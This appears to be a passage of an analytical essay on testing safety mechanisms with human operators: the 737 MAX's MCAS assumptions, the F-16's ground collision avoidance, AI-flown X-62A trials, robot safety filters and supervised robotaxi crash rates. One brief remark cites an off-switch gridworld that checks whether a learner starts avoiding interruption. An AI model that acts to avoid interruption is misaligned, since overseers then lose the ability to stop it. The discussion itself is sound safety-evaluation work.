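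In the second session, only the group with the new filter averaged less than three minutes for its final lap. At about three minutes a lap, a driver can complete only one full lap in a five-minute session and about three in the ten minutes of assistance. One bad corner could therefore decide a driver's result, and three laps are little time to develop a habit. The study provides a reason to look for over-reliance but can't show how strong it is or whether it exists.

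Lap time is also an indirect measure, because a driver might be slower in the third session out of sensible caution after losing a safety filter. A more direct test would compare how late people brake with and without the filter, or switch the filter off without warning halfway through a longer session. Switching it off without warning is safe in a simulator, and would show what happens when a mechanism fails after people have learned to trust it.

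### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing also used a simulator with pilots when it assessed the 737 MAX. The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. In manual flight with the flaps retracted, a high reading from either of two sensors activated MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again 5 seconds later if the reading stayed high. Pilots could also disconnect the stabilizer's motor with a separate pair of cutout switches.

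*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation board, the NTSB, describes how Boeing used a simulator to test what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. Engineers moved the simulated stabilizer as MCAS would, up to MCAS's maximum authority. The trim wheel beside the pilots turned, the control column became heavier and the nose dropped. Boeing classified the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and so has less demanding safety requirements.

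The engineers commanded the movement directly and did not simulate the faults that could cause it, such as a sensor wrongly reporting a high angle. That fault would also have set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The test pilots therefore had only one problem to recognize, without the other alarms competing for their attention.

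Boeing made four assumptions about pilots, in line with guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator:

- They readily recognize an unwanted movement and can counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- They don't need exceptional skill or strength.
- They act immediately to reduce heavy control forces, for instance by adjusting the trim.
- They follow the procedures they have memorized in training.

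The first accident was Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft lifted its nose for take-off, and his airspeed and altitude readings were lower than the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes of the flight, and the crew countered all but the last few of these movements.

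On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right one. This crew did appear to use the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before the crash, the flight recorder showed electric trim movements again, which suggests the switches were no longer in the cutout position. MCAS then moved the stabilizer once more. The two accidents killed 346 people.

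A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight with the same sensor fault. They noticed the repeated movements, used the cutout switches and completed the flight with manual trim. The override could work, so a test of only whether pilots can stop the stabilizer would have correctly passed it. But all three crews responded differently, and none as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between the assumptions and what the crews experienced (NTSB, 2019).

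The assumption about how quickly pilots respond was also doubtful. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from the aircraft manufacturers' association GAMA, summarizes an international review of the plane's certification. Under FAA guidance, test pilots wait before responding to a fault, allowing about one second to recognize it and one to three seconds to react. Based on this guidance, manufacturers seem to have designed aircraft assuming that airline pilots respond correctly within four seconds. The reviewers found no studies that supported these figures. In several FAA experiments, private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognize and respond to malfunctions. Airline pilots in a NASA study also took much longer than the guidance suggests, even when they expected the event.

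Putting a person in the simulator doesn't guarantee a realistic test of the operator. A test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to do about it, while an airline pilot on a routine flight doesn't expect one. An expert who has been warned and sees one clear symptom can respond almost as ideally as a scripted program.

### What became of the recommendations

The board made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It asked the FAA to have Boeing re-examine its assumptions about pilots, taking into account all the alerts that a fault might cause, to require the same for other airliners, and to notify foreign regulators. It also called for better methods of validating such assumptions and for rules requiring those methods. The last two recommendations concerned cockpit tools that show pilots which problem to deal with first.

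The FAA acted on the first recommendation before the 737 MAX returned to service. Boeing changed the software, and the new tests included the whole failure. Four airline crews flew seven realistic scenarios in a simulator without being told to perform particular actions (FAA, 2022). In one scenario a sensor vane sheared off during take-off, and in another a vane read 40 degrees wrong. The FAA concluded that no failure of the revised system requires exceptional skill or an immediate response.

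This was a much better test than the original, but a small one. Each of the four crews flew at least four of the seven scenarios, partly so that they would not see too many similar faults. If each crew flew only four, an average of 2.3 crews flew each scenario. Even if all four crews flew a scenario that one crew in five would get wrong, there would be a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that all of them handled it well. The crews also flew the 737 MAX for their airlines and surely knew about the two accidents, so a faulty sensor can't have surprised them much.

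Foreign regulators had suggested that pilots silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. In another simulator test, six FAA pilots tried this procedure and variations of it in 42 test cases. They eventually pulled the right breaker, but not with their seat belts and shoulder harnesses properly fastened, and one had to leave the seat. Pulling one of the wrong breakers also silenced the shaker but created new hazards that were hard to notice. The FAA rejected the idea. A simulation without a person and a full-size cockpit would probably have recorded the procedure as a success.

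Progress on the broader recommendations was slower. When the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again, it was still planning how to assess other airliners and said it would consider new methods and design standards. A US law then required a review of the assumptions about pilots. Under the law, applicants for new airliner certificates must use realistic pilot response times once the resulting regulations are in place, based on test data, analysis or other technical validation. The law also requires manufacturers to include airline pilots with varying levels of experience in their evaluations.

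In May 2023, GAMA still found no guidance in the main safety-assessment documents on how to validate assumptions about crews. It noted a 2022 memorandum from Europe's aviation regulator, which offers a structured method for doing so, according to ifairworthy's *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments*. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a major revision of the US rules, lists four of the board's recommendations that it addresses, but none of the seven from 2019. The FAA may have dealt with those in other ways.

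Manufacturers have filled some of the gap themselves. GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* page lists a December 2024 method for predicting crew errors. GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) followed a year later, more than six years after the board's report, and covers which pilots should take part in such tests.

### Absolute and relative validity

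A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if people produce the same values in the simulator as in the real vehicle. It has relative validity if differences between conditions have the same direction and similar size in both, even if the values themselves differ.

Suppose drivers in a simulator respond to a sound in 2.0 seconds and to a light in 2.6 seconds, while on the road they respond in 1.6 and 2.1 seconds. The simulator has good relative validity because it correctly shows that drivers respond faster to the sound, and by roughly how much. It lacks absolute validity because its response times are longer than those on the road, so an engineer shouldn't use it to decide whether 1.8 seconds of warning is enough.

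Validity also depends on what the researchers measure. In *Driving Experience and Task Demands in Simulator and Instrumented Car* (1982), Blaauw compared drivers in a simulator without motion and in a real car. The simulator had both absolute and relative validity for speed control, but only relative validity for steering, because drivers found sideways movement harder to perceive. Oh and colleagues' simulator also lacked motion, which may be a reason to trust their ranking of the filters more than the exact failure rates.

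### How long drivers need to take over

Simulators are especially important for measuring takeover time, the time a driver needs to resume control after the automation asks for help. Manufacturers need this figure to decide how early the automation must ask. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that mean takeover times averaged about 2.7 seconds but ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds.

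Much of that range comes from how the experiments were designed. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and when the request included a sound or vibration. They were slower if they had been holding a device such as a phone or looking at another task. Drivers who had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment were faster, so practice within the study can make drivers look better prepared than they would be on the road.

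Drivers may take over quickly in an urgent scenario only because they have to hurry. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control without time pressure, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Neither the urgent nor the relaxed time is the definitive takeover time, and a request would have to allow for both to come early enough for the slowest drivers.

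Eriksson, Banks and Stanton then compared the simulator with the road in *Transition to manual* (2017). Twelve other drivers used a Tesla on a public motorway and handed over or resumed control when prompted. They generally resumed control faster than the drivers in the simulator, but the times in the two settings correlated strongly. The researchers concluded that the simulator had high relative validity.

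This is encouraging, but the comparison involved different people and different vehicles, and none of the takeovers was an emergency. Researchers can't responsibly stage a near-crash on a public motorway to see whether a distracted driver reacts in time, so the evidence that simulator results match behaviour on the road is weakest for emergencies, which matter most when testing a safety mechanism. Drivers were faster on the road in calm conditions, but they may not be faster in an emergency.

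Similar average times can also hide a large difference in risk. Suppose that the median takeover time is 2.5 seconds both in a simulator and on the road, and that the driver must take over within 5 seconds. Takeover times usually have a long upper tail, so assume that their logarithms follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in the simulator and 0.5 on the road. The means are then 2.7 and 2.8 seconds, a difference too small for most experiments to detect. But 4.2% of drivers take over too late in the simulator and 8.3% on the road, so a validation study that compares only the means would miss that the failure rate doubles.

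### Choices that affect the result

**Participants.** The right participants depend on the claim being tested. Oh and colleagues recruited volunteers at a university, which suits a filter for people of mixed skill but provides little evidence about professional racing drivers. For aircraft, GAMA recommends considering language, culture, body size and experience as well as qualifications. Three of the four crews in the FAA's retest were American, although both accidents happened to foreign airlines. In the circuit-breaker test, the pilots were between 5 feet 6 inches and 6 feet 6 inches tall, while the regulation covers pilots from 5 feet 2 inches. This didn't matter because the procedure failed anyway, but a pass wouldn't have shown that it worked for shorter pilots.

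**Duration.** A short experiment with frequent faults keeps people alert, but a real supervisor may go months without a fault, and attention tends to fade over long drives. A participant can tell within ten minutes whether a filter feels jerky, but a session that short can't show whether people will still check the road after a year of using it. Researchers can lengthen sessions or bring participants back over several weeks, though both soon become expensive.

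Only the first fault can surprise a participant. An experiment in which 40 drivers each face five takeovers yields 200 measurements but only 40 unexpected events, and perhaps none if the instructions mention takeovers. Repeated events are fine for comparing two alert sounds, but researchers studying untrained reactions should report the first event separately and recruit enough people to make it informative.

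Training has a similar effect. The crews in Chappell's TCAS experiment, who had trained the day before, matched the standard pilot model much more closely than the pilots in the later radar data did. The two studies scored responses differently, so some of the gap may come from the scoring rather than the simulator. Still, a crew fresh from training is a poor substitute for one that last practised months ago.

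Engineers should introduce a fault where it would begin, so that the simulator reproduces all of its effects. For the 737 MAX, the fault to introduce was a false sensor reading rather than a stabilizer movement. This requires a simulator that links the sensor to every system that uses it, which may be why engineers are tempted to command the stabilizer directly. Similarly, if a blocked camera in a road vehicle would disable lane keeping and also remove other cars from the dashboard display, a test that only switches off lane keeping gives the driver an easier problem than the real failure would.

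The NTSB report compares the 737 MAX accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, in which ice-blocked airspeed sensors caused a succession of failure messages. French investigators found that the messages did not help the crew identify the cause quickly. Simulator tests that present each message separately can show that pilots understand all of them, yet miss the confusion the messages cause together.

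Oh and colleagues did not pay their participants, who lost only time when they crashed. That may have encouraged the reckless overtaking and made the filters intervene more than they would in a real car. Being watched can instead make people unusually careful. Researchers can add a small stake, such as a bonus that shrinks with each crash, but no ethical experiment can reproduce the fear of dying. It is hard to predict how the absence of that fear skews the results, because fear makes some people react faster and others freeze.

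## Flight and robot trials of mechanisms that intervene

Pilots tested the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, by flying towards real mountains, and they could compare when it took over with when they would have pulled up themselves. Trials of ground robots are much smaller, but some exposed problems that had not appeared in simulation.

### How an F-16 avoids the ground

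Auto GCAS automatically recovers a working aircraft that is about to hit the ground because the pilot has not noticed the danger or can't respond in time. The pilot may be disoriented, or may have lost consciousness in a hard turn. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports 34 F-16 accidents of this kind in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Earlier systems mostly warned the pilot, but a warning can't help an unconscious pilot, and even alert airline pilots often fail to follow TCAS advisories.

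The aircraft's computer gets the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and the shape of the ground from a stored elevation map. It continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with the terrain. When the predicted path touches the mapped terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until it is clear of the ground. The autopilot then returns control to the pilot, who can also end the recovery at any time.

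To wait as long as possible, the computer needs to know how much height a recovery will use. At constant speed, the height lost in the pull-up is roughly

(v²/g) · ln((n − cos θ) / (n − 1))

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration of gravity, θ is the dive angle and n is the strength of the pull in multiples of g. At 200 m/s and 5 g, an aircraft loses about 134 m when it pulls out of a 30-degree dive and only 15 m from a 10-degree dive. A real recovery needs more height because the aircraft must first roll upright and build up the pull.

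### Why nuisances came before recoveries

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' principles in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, do not impede the mission, and avoid hitting the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) also ranks preventing nuisances above recovering the aircraft. This order seems odd for a mechanism whose purpose is to prevent crashes.

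The best reason for the ranking is that pilots can turn Auto GCAS off. Suppose one version prevents 98% of ground collisions while it is on, but annoys pilots so much that they keep it off in 30% of the situations where they need it. It then prevents 0.98 × 0.70, or about 69%, of all collisions. A version that acts later might prevent only 90% while on, but if pilots keep it on in 95% of those situations, it prevents about 86% of all collisions. An unneeded 5 g pull-up could also be dangerous, for instance with another aircraft close above.

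These percentages refer to dangerous situations, not to total flying time. Pilots have the most reason to turn off an annoying system when flying low, which is also when they are most likely to need it. A pilot could therefore leave it on for 95% of flight hours and still lose much of the benefit.

The ranking makes more sense as a limit on nuisances than taken literally, because a literal reading would favour a system that never intervenes and so causes none. Nuisances must be rare enough that pilots leave the system on, and within that limit the system should prevent as many collisions as possible. The constrained reinforcement learning used with Safety Gym has the same form, except that it limits collisions instead of nuisances.

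The argument depends on how pilots react to nuisances. According to the Service to America Medals, a US awards programme for public servants, pilots at first resisted giving up control and feared nuisance alerts. That supports the designers' concern, but records of how often pilots turned the system off at different nuisance rates would be much better evidence. The argument is considerably weaker for a mechanism that nobody can turn off, because the only reasons not to act early would be the harm and disruption the interventions cause.

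### Letting pilots find the limit

The developers had pilots trigger recoveries themselves to find out when a recovery starts too early. Whitcomb and colleagues used the Pilot Activated Recovery System, which lets a disoriented pilot start the automated recovery by hand. Lyons and colleagues report that pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and started a recovery when they reached their own comfort threshold. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped to identify recoveries they had started earlier or later than they intended.

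The result was a "nuisance budget", the time between when a recovery stops being a nuisance and the last point at which the aircraft can still clear the ground. If a pilot would pull up 2 seconds before the last possible moment, the automatic recovery has to start within those 2 seconds to avoid both a nuisance activation and a crash.

Earlier projects had measured nuisances by height above the ground. The two dives above show why time is a better measure. A recovery that always starts at 134 m is just early enough for the 30-degree dive. In the 10-degree dive, the aircraft descends at only about 35 m/s, so the same recovery would start 3.4 seconds before the last possible moment, well over a 2-second limit.

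Pilots differ in how late they start a recovery, so somebody still has to choose how many nuisance activations are acceptable. Suppose pilots' start times are normally distributed, with a mean of 2.0 seconds before the last possible moment and a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. An automatic recovery 1.7 seconds before that moment would come too early for 16% of pilots, and one at 1.5 seconds for only 5%. But those 1.5 seconds also have to cover errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the predicted manoeuvre.

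Lyons and colleagues report that a single equation can approximate the time criterion, and that it is the same for all aircraft because the strength of the manoeuvre already reflects what each aircraft can do. This is plausible, but the pilots in these tests approached the ground deliberately and could concentrate on when to pull up. Pilots might accept a smaller margin in combat and want a larger one in poor visibility.

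The method is still much better than guessing a threshold or taking one from an operator model, because it measures what pilots will tolerate in the aircraft they fly. It can't find nuisances caused by a wrong map or a faulty sensor. Finding those requires ordinary low flying.

### From test flights to ordinary service

The main test phase ended in October 2010 after 103 flights, more than 141 flight hours and over 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010). Fabara gives a total of more than 2,000 recoveries for the project in 2010. The larger figure may include later flights or recoveries that pilots triggered, but even 1,600, about one every five minutes of flight, is a large number for a trial with a real fighter.

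On the final flight, the crew flew profiles typical of F-16 accidents to check that the mechanism would recover the aircraft, and flew low through deserts and canyons to check that it would not activate unnecessarily. The second test was needed because a system that pulled up at every hill would have passed the first. A design engineer on board saw the jet kick up dirt from the desert floor without a nuisance activation.

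The tests were better at finding missed recoveries than rare nuisances. Crews could provoke a recovery at will, but a nuisance that occurs once in 1,000 hours would have about a 13% chance of appearing in 141 hours. Engineers kept adjusting the path predictions, height margins and pilot displays after 2010, partly to reduce nuisances.

The test crews were awake and expected the recoveries, but this matters less than it did for the 737 MAX because the pilot doesn't have to do anything during an Auto GCAS recovery. The pilot mainly has to leave the system switched on, so the pilot's trust in it matters more than reaction time.

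Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about their trust in the system. The most important factor was its ability to avoid false alarms. The pilots also valued the reliability they had seen in testing and the familiar recovery manoeuvre, which is the same wings-level pull-up that pilots learn. They liked the two arrows on the head-up display that move toward each other as a recovery approaches, because these show when the system is about to act.

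Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might use the same arrows to fly closer to the ground. Pilots who expect the system to save them might also fly more aggressively, which could cancel some of its benefit. Interviews measure both effects poorly, because pilots may not notice or admit that they take more risks. Comparing recorded heights and dive angles from before and after the system was introduced would be more informative.

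The test pilots interviewed were also an unusual group, because they had experienced the system in operation before they judged it. Most squadron pilots would have to trust a recovery they had never needed. Mark Skoog, who helped develop the system at NASA, co-wrote the interview study, so an independent study of ordinary pilots would be stronger evidence.

The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS on its F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system saved two pilots within four months, while two others died in ground collisions in the last two months of that year. According to the Service to America Medals account, the first save changed many pilots' minds.

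*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the Air Force Research Laboratory, gives the latest official count of the system's saves as 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The total may have grown since. In 2012, the programme projected that the system would save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the fleet.

Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgment is easier to accept when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive than when the pilot might have pulled up a moment later. The laboratory also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in ground collisions. Lyons and colleagues describe a similar figure as a design target based on past accidents. The 12 saves can't confirm the 98% figure without a count of the crashes that the system failed to prevent.

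A mechanism can also fail together with the system it protects, and recoveries in a healthy aircraft, however many, give no evidence about such failures. A Taiwanese F-16V that crashed into the sea in January 2026 did not yet have Auto GCAS. A former instructor cautioned that the system could not have helped if the mission computer had failed, because it depends on that computer's data, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026).

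### Learned controllers in the X-62A

Auto GCAS takes over from a human pilot, whereas human safety pilots can take over from AI controllers in the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research. According to MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack*, the X-62A made more than 60 test flights between December 2022 and early 2026. These included mock dogfights in which it came within 2,000 feet of a human-piloted F-16 while under AI control. The safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI. MiGFlug is a commercial aviation site, so an official flight record would be more reliable.

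Even if the count of zero disengagements is exact, the controllers may have made serious mistakes. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, a release about tests in April 2026, describes enhanced safety rules that stop the AI from exceeding limits set by its users. If such rules corrected a mistake before it alarmed the pilot, the count would stay at zero. Testers should also count how often the rules intervene and record how close the aircraft comes to each limit.

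Flying a learned controller also required changes to its inputs and the systems around it. In the April tests, AI controllers intercepted an airborne target using live infrared sensor data instead of the exact position a simulator can supply. Engineers integrated another company's controller with the aircraft's computer and tested the systems on the ground before flight. The release does not compare the controllers' performance in simulation and in flight, so it is hard to tell which of these changes mattered most.

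The safety pilots' record is also weak evidence of interruptibility. They never disengaged the AI in flight because of an error, so the controllers had no such interruptions to learn from. The off-switch gridworld is unrealistic, but it interrupts the learner often enough to show whether the learner starts to avoid interruptions.

*Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reported in July that piloted flights and autonomy tests had begun on more F-16s that AI can fly.

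### A humanoid beside the wrong switch

Safety filters can also be used on robots that a person controls. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) had an operator use a virtual-reality headset to control a Unitree G1 humanoid in front of two wall-mounted electrical switches. A robot could keep workers away from dangerous equipment, but an imprecise command might make it touch the wrong switch.

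Their filter keeps the robot's tool at least 5 cm from the wrong switch and the walls while leaving the chosen switch within reach. It uses a barrier condition like the one in Oh and colleagues' racing filter and lets each step use at most 35% of the remaining margin. If the operator keeps pushing towards a forbidden object at the boundary, the arm returns to its starting pose and waits until the operator allows it to continue.

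In the simulated experiment, the robot's task was instead to press a guarded button with one finger. Liu and colleagues tested four control methods on every combination of three layouts and three sets of commands, for 9 runs per method and 36 in total. Without a filter, 5 of 9 runs were safe and complete. With the full filter, which limited both which part of the hand could touch the button and how the finger could move, all 9 were. Two versions of the filter that each left out one of these limits had 6 safe and complete runs each.

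| | Full filter in simulation | Real robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Press a button with a finger | Operate a switch with a rigid tool |
| Commands | Three prepared sets | A person with a headset |
| Position of objects | Exact | Estimated from the robot's camera |
| Permitted contact | One fingertip with the button | The tool with any part of the chosen switch |
| Task completed | 9 of 9 runs | 10 of 12 rounds |
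| Forbidden contact | None | None |
| Times the filter held the arm still | 0 | 158 |

In each of the 12 real rounds, the operator tried to use the chosen switch and then deliberately moved the tool towards the other one. The arm returned automatically in 11 rounds. Two tasks were not completed, both after the operator changed the target to the other switch, which the single-arm tool could not reach properly from where the robot stood.

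The most interesting difference is the 158 holds. Most lasted no more than two control cycles, or about 0.04 seconds, but one lasted 61 seconds. In that case, the tool had moved past the edge of the box that represented the wrong switch, and the software could no longer compute a valid safety constraint. It held the arm still, but with the tool in the same position it still couldn't compute one, so the hold continued until the operator requested a manual return. Another hold lasted almost 9 seconds because the filter rejected every step it tried. Neither problem appeared in the simulated runs with the full filter.

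Holding still is often a reasonable response to an error, but an arm stuck for a minute beside live equipment could block a person from reaching the equipment. The study used switches without power, so the hold did no harm. It showed that the system lacked a time limit or an automatic recovery, which the researchers can fix.

The results also varied with the robot's position, which a single success rate would not show. The filter changed 8% of eligible commands at one standing position and 27% at the other, which was closer to the wall. At another position the researchers tried, the arm's return pose was just inside the 5 cm boundary, so the "return" produced no visible retreat. They moved the robot back and added a check that the return pose is at least 10 cm from the wrong switch.

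The commanded tool position never came closer than 50 mm to a forbidden object, and the measured position reached 49.04 mm because the arm lagged slightly behind its commands. Both figures are distances to boxes in the robot's model, not to the real objects, so they would have been the same if the camera had placed a box 2 cm too far away. The absence of contact in all 12 rounds is better evidence of safety, but 12 rounds are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate.

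The real trial also used a different filter from the one that scored 9 of 9 in simulation. It allowed contact with the whole target, as did a simulated version that produced forbidden contact in 3 of 9 runs. In those runs, fingers touched the button's guard. The real tool had no fingers, so the simpler version may be adequate here, but the 9 of 9 score shouldn't increase confidence in it much.

The operator also approached the wrong switch deliberately. Someone who confuses the two switches might select the wrong one as the target, and the filter would then let the robot operate it. Liu and colleagues leave target identification to the operator and the usual switching procedures. To test the complete safety claim, they would need to have operators find the correct switch from an instruction, preferably with some distraction.

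### Stop buttons and collisions in public places

In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) tested three robots over three years: a litter collector in a park, a sweeper in a station underpass and a Pepper humanoid in a library. Pepper stayed attached to its charger, so the safety tests focused on the two cleaning robots. Experts on occupational safety and product certification took part.

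Both cleaning robots stopped immediately when a tester pressed the emergency stop button. This test is necessary but easy, because the tester knew where the button was and when to press it. Passers-by may not know that a robot has a stop button, and a child in front of a moving robot may be unable to reach it, so robots in public places also have to detect people and limit the force of any collision.

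The underpass sweeper detected test objects with its certified laser scanner and stopped in time. It also stopped before a stair edge. The park robot had a camera and a bumper, but only the bumper was part of a safety function. Testers still checked the camera, using objects that represented a standing and a squatting five-year-old, a hiking pole and the leg of a charcoal grill. The camera usually detected the objects but missed the grill leg, a shiny chrome pipe about 1 cm wide.

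The grill leg was a good test object because it represents an indirect danger. A robot might hit the grill gently enough to pass a collision test and still scatter hot embers. Existing test objects mostly represent adults in industrial settings, who have had some instruction about the machines around them.

The testers also drove the park robot into devices that measure force and imitate the springiness of different body parts. In a simple model of such a collision, a robot of mass m and speed v hits a body part that acts like a spring of stiffness k. All the motion energy goes into the spring, so ½mv² = ½kd², where d is the greatest compression. The peak force is

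F = kd = v · √(km)

Doubling the speed doubles the peak force. In autonomous mode, the robot's target speed was 0.3 m/s. It moved faster under remote control, and the force exceeded the acceptable limit. Testing only the autonomous mode would have missed this, although an operator may well switch to remote control when something has gone wrong and people are nearby.

Memmesheimer and colleagues ended the safety tests before the final public phase because the robots had not changed. This is the weakest part of their procedure. The park robot moved from synthetic grass on concrete to a public lawn, where its stopping distance and the behaviour of people around it could differ. The researchers also did not systematically record software versions, so it would be hard to verify later that nothing relevant had changed.

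The robots' cleaning results show how much the setting can matter. The sweeper removed all ten coffee spills in the secured area but spread the coffee around in the later public test. On the public lawn, the litter collector missed items because it avoided people and because bottle caps were stuck in the grass. Safety performance could also change between settings, and repeating a few of the passed tests in public would have checked this with little extra work.

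While assessing interaction quality, the panel noticed another safety problem. The park robot sometimes turned so quickly that people had to get out of its way. No stop-button or obstacle test had identified this. Tests with fixed objects are easy to repeat, but they don't show how people react to the robot's movements.

### How people experience turning a robot off

Pressing a stop button can also be unpleasant. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes while a robot arm appeared to watch them. A researcher then asked each student to turn off the arm to keep it from overheating. For half of them, all the motors stopped at once and the arm collapsed, while for the other half the arm slowly folded inward before the motors stopped.

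After the abrupt shutdown, 17 of 20 students described the movement in negative terms, such as "dying" or "lifeless". Only 3 of 20 did so after the gradual one, and most of the others compared it to going to sleep. The difference is large, but the arm had greeted the students, leaned towards their work and nodded, which probably encouraged them to see it as alive. They might have reacted less strongly to an arm that had spent the two minutes welding.

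The experiment doesn't show that people hesitate to use an emergency stop. The students described the shutdown after they had pressed the button, nobody was in danger, and a researcher had asked them to press it. Oberlender and Erel cite earlier experiments in which people were more reluctant to turn off a robot that seemed intelligent and agreeable, or one that protested. Hesitation is therefore worth measuring, but in a timed test with an unexpected hazard and a robot that people have worked with for longer.

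A gentle shutdown also has a drawback, because an arm that folds itself away keeps moving after the operator presses the button. That is fine at the end of a shift but dangerous if somebody's hand is in the way. Cutting the power can be dangerous too, since an arm without brakes may fall and a standing humanoid may topple. Engineers could provide a gradual shutdown for routine use and a separate emergency stop that halts the robot as quickly as it safely can. They would then need to test whether people in a hurry press the right button.

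## Road trials with safety drivers and remote operators

Developers of self-driving cars usually put a safety driver behind the wheel before they let a car drive alone on public roads. The safety driver protects other road users, but also prevents many of the crashes that would show how good the software is.

### How a supervised trial runs

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group tested self-driving cars in Arizona until 2018. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the procedure for its safety drivers. Drivers could start the automation only on routes the company had mapped. Once it was on, they had to watch the road and the software, keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, take over in an emergency, and report anything unusual.

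Uber's drivers could end automated control, which is called a disengagement, by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob. The software could also disengage itself. It warned the driver early if the car was about to leave the mapped area, but after a sudden fault the alert came only as the automation switched off. After a takeover, the driver had 10 seconds to press a tablet icon, either "Critical" for a potentially hazardous situation or "Autonomy" for odd but harmless behaviour.

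Companies count disengagements, and California for years required them to publish the totals, which depend on the drivers as well as the software. Suppose a car gets into five dangerous situations in 100,000 miles. A nervous driver handles all five and also takes over 45 times unnecessarily, which makes 50 disengagements. A relaxed driver takes over unnecessarily only 5 times but misses one of the dangerous situations and crashes, so the more dangerous trial has only 9 disengagements.

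Developers remove supervision in stages. Uber went from two people per car to one in autumn 2017. Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a monitor in the front passenger seat, where there are no pedals. It began running some cars without monitors in January 2026. California regulators still required Tesla to keep a driver behind the wheel in October 2026, according to the newsletter Understanding Robots. Cars without an onboard supervisor usually still have remote staff, who advise the software or, at Tesla, sometimes drive the car. "Driverless" below means only that nobody in the car is supervising it.

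### What the rescues hide

Let h be the rate of situations that would end in a crash if nobody stepped in, and r the share of them that the supervisor rescues. The observed crash rate is

c = h(1 − r)

Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, reports nine crashes in Austin between July and November 2025 over roughly 500,000 miles driven with a monitor on board, so c is about 18 crashes per million miles. The table shows the value of h this implies for different values of r.

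| Share rescued by the monitor | Crashes per million miles without a monitor | Miles per crash without a monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 18 | 56,000 |
| 50% | 36 | 28,000 |
| 90% | 180 | 5,600 |
| 99% | 1,800 | 560 |

The nine crashes are consistent with every row of the table. They could come from a fairly good system with useless monitors or from a terrible system with superb ones. SoylentNews' *Tesla 'Robotaxi' adds 5 more crashes in Austin in a month*, a repost of an Electrek article, argues that the monitors probably prevented further crashes. That is very plausible, but we can't tell from the crash count how many they prevented.

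Jacobs compares the nine crashes with a human average of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or one per 200,000 after allowing for unreported crashes. But companies must report bumps that most people would never mention to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, examined 736 public-road crashes of automated cars and judged only 22% serious enough for a typical police report. If the same share applied to Tesla, two of the nine crashes would count, or 4 per million miles. The institute's figure for human drivers in four cities is 4.06, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Tesla's share may well be higher than 22%, because regulators raised the reporting threshold in 2025. Even so, the claim that the cars crashed many times as often as people is weaker than it looks. There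 is even less support for claiming that they were as safe as people, because that ignores the times human operators rescued the cars.

Supervision also changes which crashes testers see. Suppose a car gets into two kinds of danger, each 10 times per million miles. One develops slowly, and the driver prevents a crash in 95% of cases. The other is sudden, and the driver prevents a crash in only 10%. Testers would record 0.5 crashes of the slow kind and 9 of the sudden kind per million miles. Engineers who set priorities by crashes alone would neglect the slow kind, even though those crashes would become 20 times as common without the driver.

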